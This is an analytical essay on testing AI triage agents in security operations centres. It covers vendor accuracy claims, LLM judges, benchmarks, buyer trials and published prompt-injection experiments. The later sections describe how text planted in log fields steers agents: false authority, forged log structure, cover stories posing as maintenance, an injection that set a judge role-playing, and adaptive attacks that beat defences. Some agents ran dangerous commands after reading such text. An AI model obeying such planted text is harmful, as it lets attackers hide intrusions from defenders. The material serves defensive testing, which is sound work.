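In *Inside the Human-AI Feedback Loop Powering CrowdStrike's Agentic Security*, CrowdStrike argues that a model trained on records of past attacks learns what happened but not why it mattered, and that an agent's accuracy will drift unless people keep checking it. Falcon Complete's analysts review and score the agent's decisions during real intrusions, and the company uses their corrections for further training. A new attack technique can therefore be added to the known answers soon after the analysts first see it, whereas a staged test would require someone to write an incident first.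 This is a good reason to keep scoring, though the post gives no figures for how fast accuracy drifts or how much the feedback helps.

The published figure has hardly changed either. In February 2025, it applied to alerts from laptops and servers. By December, CrowdStrike was also applying it to alerts about user accounts and cloud services, and the 2026 product page, CrowdStrike's *Charlotte AI*, still gives it as over 98 per cent. The company may well measure performance constantly, but customers can't tell from one unchanging figure whether the agent is getting better or worse, or whether it does equally well on all three kinds of alert.

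Expert answers also need to be independent of the agent. CrowdStrike trained the agent on millions of Falcon Complete's earlier decisions, so a fair test has to use decisions that weren't used in training. The experts should reach their verdicts without seeing the agent's. Falcon Complete's analysts use Charlotte AI in their daily work, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether they had seen its verdicts on the alerts used for the score.

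*Inside Elastic's agentic SOC*, published in August 2026, reports that the agents in the company's own security operations centre reached verdicts that matched analysts' reasons for closing cases 92 per cent of the time, up from about 60 per cent. Elastic kept the same model but gave the agents more context, including instructions for each detection rule, data on users who had recently joined or were about to leave, and the outcomes of cases under the same rule from the past 30 days. Much of the rise is probably real, since an agent with a record showing that 48 of a rule's last 50 alerts were false has a better basis for a verdict.

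Analysts see the AI's verdict before they close the case, and Elastic added a Slack button that closes it and records the AI as correct in one click, while disagreeing takes more effort. If analysts now accept some wrong verdicts they would once have caught, agreement rises even though the agent hasn't improved. Those closures then enter the history that the agents consult, and one agent is instructed to treat the analysts' choices as the truth, so accepted errors can contribute to later ones.

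A later post on Elastic's website is titled *How Elastic's SOC decided to let AI close 12% of cases on its own*. When the agent closes a case alone, there is no analyst's decision to compare with its verdict. A SOC can keep the measurement reliable by setting aside a random sample of alerts, including some that the agent closed alone, for analysts to judge without seeing its verdicts.

### What 98 per cent agreement can hide

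Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts, 100 of them are real attacks (a base rate of 1 per cent), and the experts judge every alert correctly. A program that closed every alert without reading it would be useless, because it would miss all 100 attacks, but it would still agree with the experts on the 9,900 false alarms. Its agreement rate would be 99 per cent, higher than the minimum CrowdStrike advertises.

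An agent that agrees with the experts on 98 per cent of 10,000 alerts disagrees with them on 200. Those 200 could all be false alarms that it passed to an analyst unnecessarily, or they could include all 100 attacks in the set.

Two other measures distinguish these agents. Recall is the share of real attacks that the agent labels as attacks. Precision is the share of its attack labels that are correct. The table shows both for the invented SOC.

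| What the agent does | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms escalated | Agreement | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closes every alert | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99% | 0% | undefined |
| Misses every attack | 0 | 100 | 100 | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| Misses half the attacks | 50 | 50 | 150 | 98% | 50% | 25% |
| Catches every attack | 100 | 0 | 200 | 98% | 100% | 33% |

How much the agreement rate reveals depends on the base rate. If a is the agreement rate and b the base rate, the worst possible recall is

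1 − (1 − a) / b

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. With 98 per cent agreement, the guaranteed recall is zero when 2 per cent of alerts or fewer are real attacks. It rises to 80 per cent when a tenth are real and to 96 per cent when half are. CrowdStrike's figure would therefore be impressive if its alerts were mostly genuine, and it would say little about missed attacks if they were mostly false. The alerts that reach Falcon Complete may well contain a larger share of real attacks than the invented example does, and an agent trained on expert decisions is unlikely to miss every attack. The published figure just can't rule it out.

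The base rate matters even more if customers follow another CrowdStrike suggestion and make their detection rules more sensitive. The company argues that accurate triage on a nearly unlimited scale lets a SOC do this because the agent will handle the extra false alarms. If an agent has 99 per cent recall and wrongly escalates 1 per cent of false alarms, in the SOC above it would catch 99 attacks and escalate 99 false alarms, a precision of 50 per cent. If more sensitive rules produced 100,000 alerts, of which 110 were real, the same agent would catch about 109 attacks and escalate about 1,000 false alarms. Catching ten more attacks may be worth it, but precision would fall to about 10 per cent and analysts would have ten times as many false alarms to read.

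To settle the question, CrowdStrike would need to publish four counts for a stated period: attacks caught, attacks missed, false alarms closed and false alarms escalated. Readers could then calculate recall, precision and the base rate. Separate counts for laptops and servers, user accounts and cloud services would show whether a good result on one hides a poor result on another. The company would also need to say how it chose the alerts, whether it had kept them out of training, whether the experts had seen the agent's verdicts, and how often two experts agree with each other. An agent's score of 98 per cent means something different if experts agree on only 97 per cent of alerts than if they almost never disagree.

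The number of real attacks in the sample matters more than the number of alerts. To be 95 per cent confident that recall is at least 99 per cent, a tester needs about 300 real attacks, and the AI feature has to catch all of them. If 1 per cent of alerts are real attacks, experts would have to judge about 30,000 alerts to find that many. Detecting a decline takes even more attacks. A tester would need about 430 different attacks in each round to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in recall from 95 to 90 per cent, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false signal. A company with CrowdStrike's volume of alerts can probably manage this, but most of its customers could not.

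### When a language model does the scoring

Few vendors can pay experts to read thousands of answers every time an engineer changes a prompt, so many of them use an LLM judge instead. The judge receives the output, the criteria and often a reference answer, and returns a score with a reason. It is quick and cheap enough to run after every change.

Writing the rubric, the list of criteria, takes most of the work. Elastic started with a spreadsheet of realistic questions and checked the answers by hand, according to its 2025 account, *Behind the scenes of Elastic Security's generative AI features*. The company later built a set of approved example answers and had a judge compare new outputs with them. One rubric item checks whether each attack summary is "at least partially similar" to the expected one and describes the same incident. Another might check whether the answer includes every known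 user ID. Several narrow questions work better than asking for one overall grade, because engineers can see which item failed. Elastic discarded any prompt whose accuracy fell below 85 per cent.

A language model wrote some of those example answers, and a person decided whether they were good enough. This saves a lot of writing, but it may favour models that write in a similar style. Elastic also used a judge inside the product to send weak answers back for another attempt before the user saw them. If a vendor uses the same judge for both jobs, it tests the feature on answers that judge has already filtered, and neither stage will catch the errors the judge misses.

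A vendor therefore has to test the judge as well. Burton, Shala and Das, in *LLM as a Judge*, describe how the security company Trend Micro did this. They collected more than 800 attacks on a language model, together with its responses, and people labelled each attack as successful or not. Several models then did the same job, and the researchers compared their answers with the human labels. Most of the attacks had failed, so a judge that always answered "failed" would have looked accurate, just like the program that closes every alert. The researchers therefore also used the F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

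F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A judge that finds no successful attacks scores zero. Most of the models did about equally well, though newer ones have since replaced them. The team later trained its own judge on its labelled examples and collected a fresh set to test it. CrowdStrike's figure needs the same separation between training and test examples.

Even a fairly good judge can hide part of a decline. Suppose a judge passes 98 per cent of good answers and 30 per cent of bad ones. If a feature is right 95 per cent of the time, about 94.6 per cent of its answers will pass. If its accuracy drops to 90 per cent, 91.2 per cent will pass. The pass rate falls by only 3.4 percentage points when accuracy falls by five, because the judge passes some of the new mistakes.

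LLM judges also have well-known biases. They tend to rate longer answers higher, the order of two answers can affect which one they choose, and they may favour text from their own family of models. Testers can check for the first two by comparing scores for long and short answers and showing each pair in both orders. Elastic removes model names, which helps with the third, but a judge may still respond to a familiar style. Elastic allows either a person or a language model to judge its staged intrusion and doesn't specify which produced the published scores. SentinelLABS's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* criticises security benchmarks for often using one vendor's models as both contestant and judge.

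AI judges make some mistakes because they lack the relevant facts. In one of Trend Micro's tests, a model recommended installing a Python package named "mlj", which is a machine learning framework for Julia, a different programming language. GPT-4, acting as judge, didn't notice. Burton and colleagues solved this by having a language model extract the package names and ordinary software look each one up in the official registry. A judge also failed to recognise that a model had leaked its secret instructions until the researchers gave it the original instructions to compare. A judge of incident summaries likewise needs the logs or the tool trace. Without them, it can assess whether a summary sounds plausible but not whether the user account named in it ever logged in.

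Attackers can also target the judge. Burton and colleagues sent a model a disguised role-playing instruction, which the model decoded but did not follow. When they passed that harmless response to a judge built on Meta's Llama models, the judge in one case began playing the role. Security products are especially exposed to this because a good summary of an attack may quote the attacker's words. Trend Micro recommends checking that the judge's reply has the proper form of an evaluation. This check would catch a judge that starts role-playing, but not an injected sentence that makes the judge return a correctly formatted pass.

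## The case for tests by outsiders and buyers

A vendor that scores its own AI feature chooses the incidents, the judge and the figure it publishes, and each choice can make the feature look better than it is, even if the vendor is honest. Suppose a triage agent judges 90 per cent of alerts correctly, and the vendor has ten equally reasonable sets of 100 test alerts. The agent's scores will vary by chance, and the best of the ten will average a little over 94 per cent. A vendor that publishes the best score is reporting a real result, but a buyer should still expect 90 per cent. Supporters of outside testing want the buyer, or someone with no product to sell, to make these choices.

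The buyer also bears most of the loss when a feature dismisses a real attack. CrowdStrike's standard terms for the sensor that runs on each protected machine cap the company's total liability at $100 and do not guarantee that the software will find every threat. They also make the customer solely responsible for testing the software before deploying it. Customers with a separate contract may have better terms.

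### Four public benchmarks

A vendor that uses a public benchmark, a shared set of test questions for scoring models, can't pick its own questions. But SentinelLABS examined four of these benchmarks and concluded that none could show whether deploying a model would improve a security team's defences. The four were ExCyTIn-Bench from Microsoft, CyberSOCEval and CyberSecEval 3 from Meta, and CTIBench from the Rochester Institute of Technology.

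SentinelLABS mainly objects that the benchmarks consist of isolated questions, while SOC analysts work through a queue of partly related alerts and have to decide what to look up, what to ignore and when to escalate. In CyberSOCEval and CTIBench, someone has already chosen the question and gathered the evidence. ExCyTIn-Bench is closer to real work because the model has to search a database of logs, but it still scores answers to set questions. None of the four benchmarks measures how quickly a team detects or contains an attack. SentinelLABS wants tests in which asking for more data carries a penalty, ignoring an important signal loses marks, and "I don't know, let me check" is sometimes the best answer.

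SentinelLABS also objects to judges that come from the same company as the models they grade. In ExCyTIn-Bench, for example, one OpenAI model wrote the questions, another graded the answers, and OpenAI models took the top five places, according to SC Media's *Microsoft announces open-source benchmark for AI agent cybersecurity investigations*. They may have been the best models, and having a person or another company's model grade the same answers again could show whether they were. SentinelLABS goes too far in its summary when it writes that every benchmark uses language models to evaluate other models. By its own account, CyberSOCEval and CTIBench used models to write questions but scored the answers against a fixed key. It also credits Meta with checking the judge of phishing messages in CyberSecEval 3 against human raters.

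The third complaint is about missing error bars, the ranges within which the true scores probably lie. SentinelLABS found none for ExCyTIn-Bench. In the results that SC Media reports, GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting scored 37.5 per cent and GPT-5-mini scored 36.9. With 589 questions, chance could shift either score by up to four points either way, so the gap is very weak evidence that GPT-5 is better at the task. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because all the questions come from eight staged attacks, and a model that misreads one attack may get many of the questions about it wrong.

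Finally, all four benchmarks use well-known material that was almost certainly in the models' training data. A model may then reproduce a memorized answer instead of working it out. CTIBench partly addresses this by separating material from before and after the models' training cutoff. A buyer's own incidents largely avoid the problem because they have never been public.

SentinelLABS is the research arm of SentinelOne, a vendor that competes with Microsoft and gains if buyers distrust Microsoft's benchmark. But the benchmarks are public, so readers can check most of SentinelLABS's objections. The critique also suggests that independence is not enough, because CTIBench comes from a university, which has no security product to promote, and still has the same exam format as the others. All four benchmarks also score models alone, whereas a customer buys a model together with the vendor's prompts,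 tools and filters.

### Who tests security products now

The best-known outside test of whole products is ATT&CK Evaluations, run by the US non-profit MITRE. According to Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, MITRE's staff study a real hacking group, rebuild its tools and use them to break into an imitation company network while the vendors' products monitor it. MITRE then publishes what each product detected, without ranking the vendors. Vendors take part voluntarily.

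An outside tester can include conditions that a vendor would have little reason to put in its own demonstration. In the 2025 round, MITRE added machines with no security software installed, such as employees' own laptops. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that these were a blind spot for many of the products.

Vendors can also decline to take part. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) reports that MITRE's main test had 30 participants in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft withdrew in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said they wanted to concentrate on developing their products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that taking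 part demands a lot of staff time. He said his team tries to make the test harder every year and conceded that it may have gone too far. In 2024 the team had begun recording how many alerts each product raised, which exposes products that catch attacks by flagging almost everything.

Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, called the evaluations "vendor theater", in which companies spend heavily on good publicity instead of better security. The published results are open to this criticism. Forrester's Allie Mellen warns in SecurityWeek that a vendor claiming 100 per cent has probably shown only the parts that suit it, switched on settings that no real customer would use, or treated the exercise as a contest. A vendor therefore cannot choose the scenarios in an independent test, but it can still choose which results to publicize.

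MITRE set up an advisory council in February 2026 to help sustain the programme, and at least one vendor, Field Effect (2026), announced that it would take part in that year's round. The larger vendors also have a new alternative in PIVOT, which the British test laboratory SE Labs launched in September 2026 with Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos among the participants. SE Labs staff imitate known hacking groups and follow each attack to the end, so that buyers can tell whether a product stopped an attack or only detected it. Poireault reports that SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027. In the meantime, another laboratory, AV-Comparatives, held its own test, which 11 of 14 products passed (*Toughest Test Yet*, 2026).

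The MITRE and SE Labs programmes measure whether a product detects or blocks an attack, according to their organisers. Neither description mentions scoring an AI feature's verdicts. This is a large gap, because a triage agent starts work only after something has raised an alert. A product could detect every step of a staged intrusion and earn an excellent result even if its agent, when switched on, would close half of the alerts as false alarms.

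Two newer methods deal with AI, but neither tests whether an AI feature in a SOC can tell an attack from a false alarm. The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body whose members include vendors and testers, released its draft *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* in June 2026. The guidelines cover products that protect a customer's AI agents from attack, such as a filter that stops an office assistant from sending files to a stranger. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* has 32 scenarios for similar products.

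MITRE or SE Labs could probably fill the gap by extending their existing tests. They already know exactly what the attackers did in each staged intrusion, so they can check an agent's verdicts against it. They would need to add a realistic number of false alarms, run the vendor's agent on the alerts and publish its mistakes of each kind. Until someone does this, customers who want independent evidence about a triage agent will mostly have to produce it themselves.

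### How a buyer can run a trial

The procedure below combines AMTSO's draft with the steps in SimSpace's *Evaluating Security Vendor AI Performance*. Much of the AMTSO draft applies equally well to triage agents. SimSpace sells simulated networks for this kind of test, so it has an interest in recommending them.

The buyer first measures how well its own team does without the feature, which it may never have done. Analysts work through test incidents, preferably mixed into their normal queue, and someone records how many attacks they catch, how many false alarms they escalate and how long each case takes.

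Next, the buyer should build an isolated copy of the environment. SimSpace warns against ever using a live network to test an agent that can make changes. For a hosted product, the buyer can open a separate account and connect it to dummy machines and mailboxes, with the detection rules and permissions it plans to use for real. AMTSO wants such tests to use only synthetic or approved data, with no real passwords or customer records. Testers should record the product version, the settings and, if the vendor discloses it, the model. Between runs, they should clear anything the agent has remembered, such as lessons from analysts, unless they are testing its memory.

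The buyer then replays incidents with known outcomes. Past cases from its own network are the most realistic, but they can reveal the answer. If the old case file is still in the system, the agent may read what the analysts decided. Threat intelligence also improves with hindsight. A look-up of a malicious file might have returned nothing on the day of the attack but dozens of detections a year later. Testers can delete the old verdicts, but they may not be able to hide later findings about a file, so they should rely more on recent incidents and on attacks they stage themselves. Many companies already hire penetration testers to break into their networks, and the logs from those exercises are useful because everyone knows what the intruders did.

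The set also needs harmless activity that looks dangerous. AMTSO's examples include an authorised bulk data export and administrators' routine scripts. AMTSO tells testers to report false positives separately so that a good detection score can't hide them.

Few buyers will have the roughly 300 attacks needed to show 99 per cent recall. If a buyer has 40 and the agent catches them all, its recall is probably at least 93 per cent, which may not be enough to let it close alerts on its own. Rejecting a bad agent is much easier. An agent with 70 per cent recall would miss about 12 of the 40, and the buyer would know within days.

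Testers can now add injection attempts by planting instructions in the fields that outsiders control and running every attack with and without the planted text. AMTSO normally counts an attack scenario as valid only if the harm can occur when the protection is switched off. For a triage agent, the equivalent check is that it reaches the right verdict without the planted text.

Each pair needs several runs because outputs vary, and AMTSO asks testers to report the spread of results instead of a single pass or fail. It also suggests repeating the unmodified runs at the end, which would show whether the vendor had changed the model during the trial. AMTSO has a separate category for a model that flags something suspicious while the harmful action still goes ahead. A triage agent would fail in this way if it flagged a strange instruction in an email and then closed the incident.

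The last stage is a trial on live alerts in which the feature can give advice, but the buyer removes its permission to close or change anything. Analysts reach their own verdicts before they see the feature's, and a senior colleague reviews every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements.

A live trial is much better at measuring false alarms than missed attacks. Suppose a SOC receives 500 alerts a day and one in 500 is a real attack. In a month, the agent will judge nearly 15,000 false alarms but only about 30 attacks, and perhaps none of the attackers will attempt an injection. The buyer will know quite precisely how much work the agent saves, but will still need the replayed and seeded attacks to judge what it misses.

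If the feature will only advise, its accuracy matters less than the accuracy of the analysts who use it. SimSpace recommends testing people and agents together. Half of the team could handle one batch of cases with the agent's advice while the other half works without it, and then they could swap for the next batch. Some of the advice should be wrong, so that the buyer can find out whether its analysts notice a bad verdict or just accept it. This matters because Microsoft's own red team got past human approval more consistently than any other safeguard.

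The results may differ a lot between kinds of alert, so a sensible buyer would let the agent close only the kinds it handled at least as well as the team did.

### Cost, access and secrecy

These tests take money and skilled people. SimSpace rates a realistic simulated network as the most faithful and most expensive of the four approaches it compares. MITRE has 12 to 15 people working on its evaluations, more than many companies have in their whole security team. But most of the cost comes from building a network and inventing attacks. Replaying saved logs and running a trial without permissions mainly take analysts' time, and a company that can't spare that time can at least plant a few dozen injections. Guidance is also becoming easier to find. *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, draws on tests by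 more than 30 companies.

Buyers also lack the vendor's access to the prompt and the filters, which limits how well they can explain or fix a fault. But they can still count mistakes, and they need that count to decide how much to let the agent do. They can send the failures to the vendor to diagnose.

The vendor also controls who may try the product. Under CrowdStrike's general terms, the company must approve an evaluation, either side can end it at any time, and only the customer's own employees may use the product during it. A customer without the skills to test the product therefore can't bring in a test laboratory before buying. After buying, it may use contractors, as long as they don't compete with CrowdStrike.

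Secrecy is a harder problem, because publishing an injection that works lets attackers copy it, and publishing the scenarios in advance lets vendors prepare for them. AMTSO tells testers either to follow responsible disclosure, which means letting the vendor fix a new weakness before publishing it, or to remove the dangerous details. In the PIVOT pilot, SE Labs barred vendors from re-tuning their products during the test, apart from the standard updates that all customers receive. Before it publishes, it also makes the underlying evidence for PIVOT available to analysts at Gartner and Forrester, two firms that advise companies on technology. Readers then don't have to rely on the laboratory alone, though they do have to trust the analysts. Buyers who test privately have less of this problem because they can keep their scenarios in-house.

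### What the contracts allow

Contracts can restrict both testing and what people may say about it. SC Media reports that Microsoft's researchers left Google's Gemini models out of the ExCyTIn-Bench results because Google's terms did not allow benchmarking. According to Security Risk Advisors' *Examining the ExCYTIn-Bench Approach for Benchmarking AI Incident Response Capabilities*, the researchers had already published a score for one Gemini model, roughly equal to that of a Llama 4 model, and later removed it. Nothing suggests that the score was embarrassing, but its removal left anyone choosing between models without a figure for one of the leading families.

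That restriction applied to a model, but security products can carry similar ones. CrowdStrike's general terms forbid customers to run stress tests or competitive benchmarks, or to publish any performance data. An exception lets customers compare the products with others for internal use, so the buyer's trial described above is mostly allowed. The seeded injections are less certain because CrowdStrike could regard them as a stress test, so a careful buyer would get written permission first. Other vendors' terms may differ, and buyers should read them before planning a trial.

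Such clauses have a reasonable defence, because a competitor could deliberately configure a product badly and publish the poor result, and an honest customer could misconfigure it by mistake and do the same. But a vendor can protect itself against bad tests without banning publication. AMTSO recommends that testers keep their prompts, logs and tool traces long enough for vendors to review and dispute the results.

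The ban does the most damage when public testing is voluntary. CrowdStrike takes part in both MITRE's evaluations and PIVOT, so it allows some outsiders to publish results about its products, but it chooses which ones. If it dislikes a public test, it can withdraw, and a customer who then runs the same test is not allowed to publish the outcome. A hundred customers could each find that an agent misses the same kind of attack, and the next buyer would still have to discover it again. Large customers are in the best position to change this because, before signing, they can negotiate for the right to share trial results with other customers.

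## Whether adversarial tests catch the attacks that matter

A vendor's red team or a careful buyer can plant instructions in test alerts to learn how the feature responds to the attacks on their list. Real attackers will try others, so a good result is only as reliable as the list. Several experiments since 2025 suggest that many lists are poor.

### Instructions hidden in log fields

Pandey and Bhujang ran one of the most systematic public experiments on security logs. For each condition, they generated 200 log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks of six kinds, such as SQL injection and password guessing. They gave every malicious entry a short text meant to mislead the model, placed in a randomly chosen field that an outsider can write to. GPT-4o-mini then either labelled the entries, summarised them or recommended a response.

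The added text was one of four types. A direct override is a command to ignore the model's earlier instructions. False authority is text written as if by a senior member of the SOC who has already cleared the activity. Forged structure is a fake end to the log entry, followed by an official-looking verdict. Disguised encoding is an instruction made to look like machine-generated text.

Pandey and Bhujang tried each class with no defence and with three simple ones. The "structured" defence marks where each field begins and ends and tells the model that the contents are untrusted. The "sanitised" defence also filters out suspicious phrases. The "constrained" defence has the markings but no filter, and forces the model's answer into a fixed form, such as one of three labels. Together these choices make 48 conditions. The table shows how often the attacks worked with no defence and with the constrained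 one.

| Class of attack | Labels: none | Labels: constrained | Summaries: none | Summaries: constrained | Advice: none | Advice: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct override | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| False authority | 68% | 33% | 49% | 24% | 34% | 20% |
| Forged structure | 17% | 16% | 96% | 38% | 39% | 10% |
| Disguised encoding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An attack on labelling succeeded if the model called a malicious entry benign. An attack on advice succeeded if the model recommended doing nothing or discouraged escalation. A summary counted as corrupted if it left out the attack, accepted the planted instruction or ended by calling the activity benign when the log showed otherwise. The main non-zero figures have a margin of error of about seven to nine points.

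Averaged over all classes and jobs, the attack success rate fell from 26.6 per cent with no defence to 17.3 per cent with the structured defence, 13.2 with the sanitised one and 11.8 with the constrained one. But that average includes disguised encoding, which never worked and which an attacker would soon drop. If the attacker uses the best class for each job, the averages are 68, 43, 26 and 30 per cent, in the same order. The constrained defence then looks slightly worse than the sanitised one instead of slightly better. The four-point gap is too small to show which is better, but 30 per cent is a much better measure of the danger remaining under the constrained defence than 11.8.

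Marking the fields cut the success rate of false-authority attacks on labelling from 68 to 15 per cent, but adding a second defence, which forced the model to choose from fixed labels, raised it to 33 per cent. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that a forged claim of authority changes more decisions when the model has few permitted answers, though they didn't test this explanation. A vendor that tests its defences one at a time could easily miss this effect.

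The researchers report no results for the same malicious entries without added text, so readers can't separate the errors that text caused from the model's ordinary mistakes. The entries with disguised encoding offer a rough substitute. The model made no scored errors on them, so it probably made few ordinary mistakes. The logs were synthetic, and the model was small, is now old, and had no tools. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about any product on sale today, but the pattern is useful to anyone designing a test.

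### What belongs on the list

Direct overrides are the best-known form of prompt injection, and a hurried tester would probably start with them. In this experiment they never produced a benign label, with or without defences. A vendor that tested labelling only with direct overrides could have reported perfect resistance, even though two thirds of the attacks using false authority got past the unprotected model. Pandey and Bhujang think direct overrides fail because developers train models to resist them.

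Old attack phrases are also weak against newer models. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) had two Gemini models triage alerts from a simulated company, with and without fixed, instruction-like text in each case. When every field the attacker could write to contained such text, it led Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to close one attack and keep open three that it would otherwise have closed. It led Gemini 4 to close none, and made that model more inclined to call the cases malicious. A crude instruction can evidently give an attacker away, as it did in the phishing tests by Hasan and colleagues.

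Malicious instructions are more dangerous when they resemble ordinary work. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as agents that read cloud logs to diagnose faults and can run commands to fix them. These agents aren't security products, but they read the same sort of text. GPT-4o resisted an obvious override in all five trials, but in all five it obeyed a log entry that presented the attacker's command as a routine repair procedure.

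Filters did no better. Of Shah's 32 attacks, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield flagged one and Google's Model Armor flagged none. Both recognised the same attacks when Shah removed the surrounding log format (timestamps, service names and error messages). A vendor that tests its filter on bare attack phrases is therefore measuring its performance on text that a SOC will seldom handle.

Attackers can also spread an instruction over several log entries to evade filters that examine entries one at a time. Karanjai and colleagues report a 76.4 per cent success rate for this method. Their ordinary injections succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time on average against three production models without defences. That is far above Canale's results with fixed text, but the two studies differed in their models, the attackers' aims and the definition of success, so neither study's results would be a safe guess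 for another system.

Each job also needs its own test. Forged structure corrupted 17 per cent of the unprotected model's labels and 96 per cent of its summaries, so a vendor that tested only labelling would have badly underestimated the risk to its summaries. The scoring has to fit the job as well. Pandey and Bhujang counted no explicit benign labels in the corrupted summaries, because the model usually left out the attack or played it down. (Their count may be too strict, since the one summary they print describes the entry as classified as benign.) A tester therefore has to check whether the summary reports the attack, because searching for the word "benign" would miss these failures.

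The definition of a successful attack also matters when testing agents. In Shah's test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran an attacker's exact command in 160 trials, and it recognised the injection in 115 of them. But in 31 of the trials it ran some other dangerous command, which it never did in 50 trials on harmless logs, so the planted text had apparently influenced it. The attack success rate is zero if the tester counts only the attacker's exact command, and 19 per cent if the tester counts any dangerous command.

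Testing against a simulated model, which a vendor might do to save money, can show that the test software runs properly but provides almost no evidence about whether a product is safe. Pandey and Bhujang wrote a program that imitates a model's decisions using success rates from earlier research. It predicted that direct overrides would work on 92 per cent of unprotected labels, but the real figure was zero. Across all conditions, the correlation between predicted and actual success was 0.22 for labels, 0.42 for summaries and 0.47 for advice, where 1 would be a perfect match.

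An attack's success rate may also be zero because the attack never reached the model. *The blind sentinel*, from Emerging Evaluations Project, tested five small open models that summarised logs retrieved by search software. A planted entry was designed to put the attacker's email address in the summary. It succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs, or 16.1 per cent. With ten logs, one of them poisoned, the rate was 60.4 per cent. With 100 logs it was zero, but the search never retrieved the poisoned entry, so that result doesn't show that the models resisted the attack. With 50 logs the rate was also zero, even though the search retrieved the entry every time.

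Those two zeros should be treated differently. Where the search missed the entry, a better search or a narrower question from the analyst could let the attack succeed. Analysts investigating a suspected break-in usually do narrow the question, so the ten-log result is probably more relevant than its share of the runs suggests. Test records should therefore show whether the planted text reached the model. Seymour builds this check into the method by first cataloguing which attacker-written fields survive ingestion into a working SIEM, then testing whether text in each field can steer an agent.

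### What zero successes show

Suppose a tester makes 120 independent attempts with one kind of attack, and all of them fail. The true success rate may be zero, but it may also be low enough for 120 failures in a row to be unsurprising. If the rate is p, the chance of n straight failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

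For 120 attempts, the bound is about 2.5 per cent. That sounds low until the attacker tries again. The chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 2.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has about a 72 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Against a public website, that takes 50 web requests, which cost the attacker almost nothing.

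If the true success rate is at the upper bound, an attacker who makes as many attempts as the tester did has a 95 per cent chance of getting through, whether that number is 30 or 3,000. A tester therefore has to make many more attempts than the attacker is likely to. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an attacker making 50 attempts has no more than a 5 per cent chance of getting through, the tester needs to make about 2,900 attempts and have them all fail. That many attempts have to be automated, because a person can't type them all by hand.

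The attempts also have to differ from one another. Shah's 160 trials of each model consisted of 32 texts, each tried five times. If all 160 were independent, zero successes would put the upper bound at about 2 per cent. If a model always reacts the same way to the same text, there are only 32 independent trials and the bound is about 9 per cent. The right bound is probably between the two. Running the same 32 texts another hundred times would enlarge the sample without lowering the 9 per cent bound.

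Pandey and Bhujang's 120 malicious entries have a similar weakness, because they came from templates for six kinds of attack. Even if every direct override failed, that would put an upper limit only on the success rate of direct overrides. Attacks that claimed false authority succeeded 68 per cent of the time on the same unprotected labelling task, and more tests with other kinds of attack would not have revealed this.

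The statistics are more useful after a failure. If an attack worked in 10 of 120 attempts before a fix and in none of 120 after it, the fix almost certainly helped against that attack. The vendor still can't conclude that no other attack would work.

### Attackers who adapt

A vendor fixes the failures that its adversarial tests reveal, so by release the product passes most of those tests. An attacker starts from the finished product and looks for attacks that still work. Passing the same tests again is therefore weak evidence that the product will resist that attacker.

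In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of these defences had let almost nothing through in their developers' own tests. When the researchers attacked each one with methods suited to it, most failed more than 90 per cent of the time. The automated attacks worked by repeated trial and scoring, much like the phishing loop that Tan and colleagues built.

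Two of the 12 defences closely resemble the structured defence in the log experiment. One marks the trusted parts of the prompt, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against them as little as 1 per cent of the time, while the adaptive search beat both more than 95 per cent of the time. Human entrants in a competition with more than 500 participants also beat both, finding 265 successful attacks on the first and 178 on the second.

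These figures show that a defense can stop nearly every attack on a fixed list and still fail almost completely against an attacker who keeps trying. They don't predict how often a SOC product would fail. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, some of their methods need access to the model's internals, and their injection tests didn't involve security logs.

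Canale's experiment comes closer to a real SOC. After the fixed text had failed, Canale had a second language model write new text for the fields an attacker controls, trying again after seeing only the triage model's verdict. The texts that worked were cover stories rather than commands, and made the intrusion look like approved maintenance or a routine check. Flash-Lite closed six of 27 attacks at the first attempt and 15 within eight attempts. Gemini 4 closed four of 24 at the first attempt and no more within four attempts. These totals exclude the attacks that the models had closed without any added text, which were 19 of 46 for Flash-Lite and four of 28 for Gemini 4.

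Telling a model to treat every field as data doesn't help much here, because a cover story can mislead the model without giving it instructions. Harmless alerts often come with true explanations of the same kind, so a triage agent that ignored all such explanations would escalate nearly everything.

Repeated attempts also beat fewer cases than they would have if each attempt had been independent. With an independent 22 per cent chance per attempt, eight attempts on Flash-Lite would have beaten about 86 per cent of the cases, but they beat 56 per cent. For Gemini 4, the same formula predicts about 52 per cent after four attempts, and the actual figure was 17 per cent. Some alerts are evidently easy to explain away and others are very hard. This is reassuring for a defender with one particular alert to protect, but less so for a company with thousands of alerts, since an intruder can often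 choose a route that produces the easy kind.

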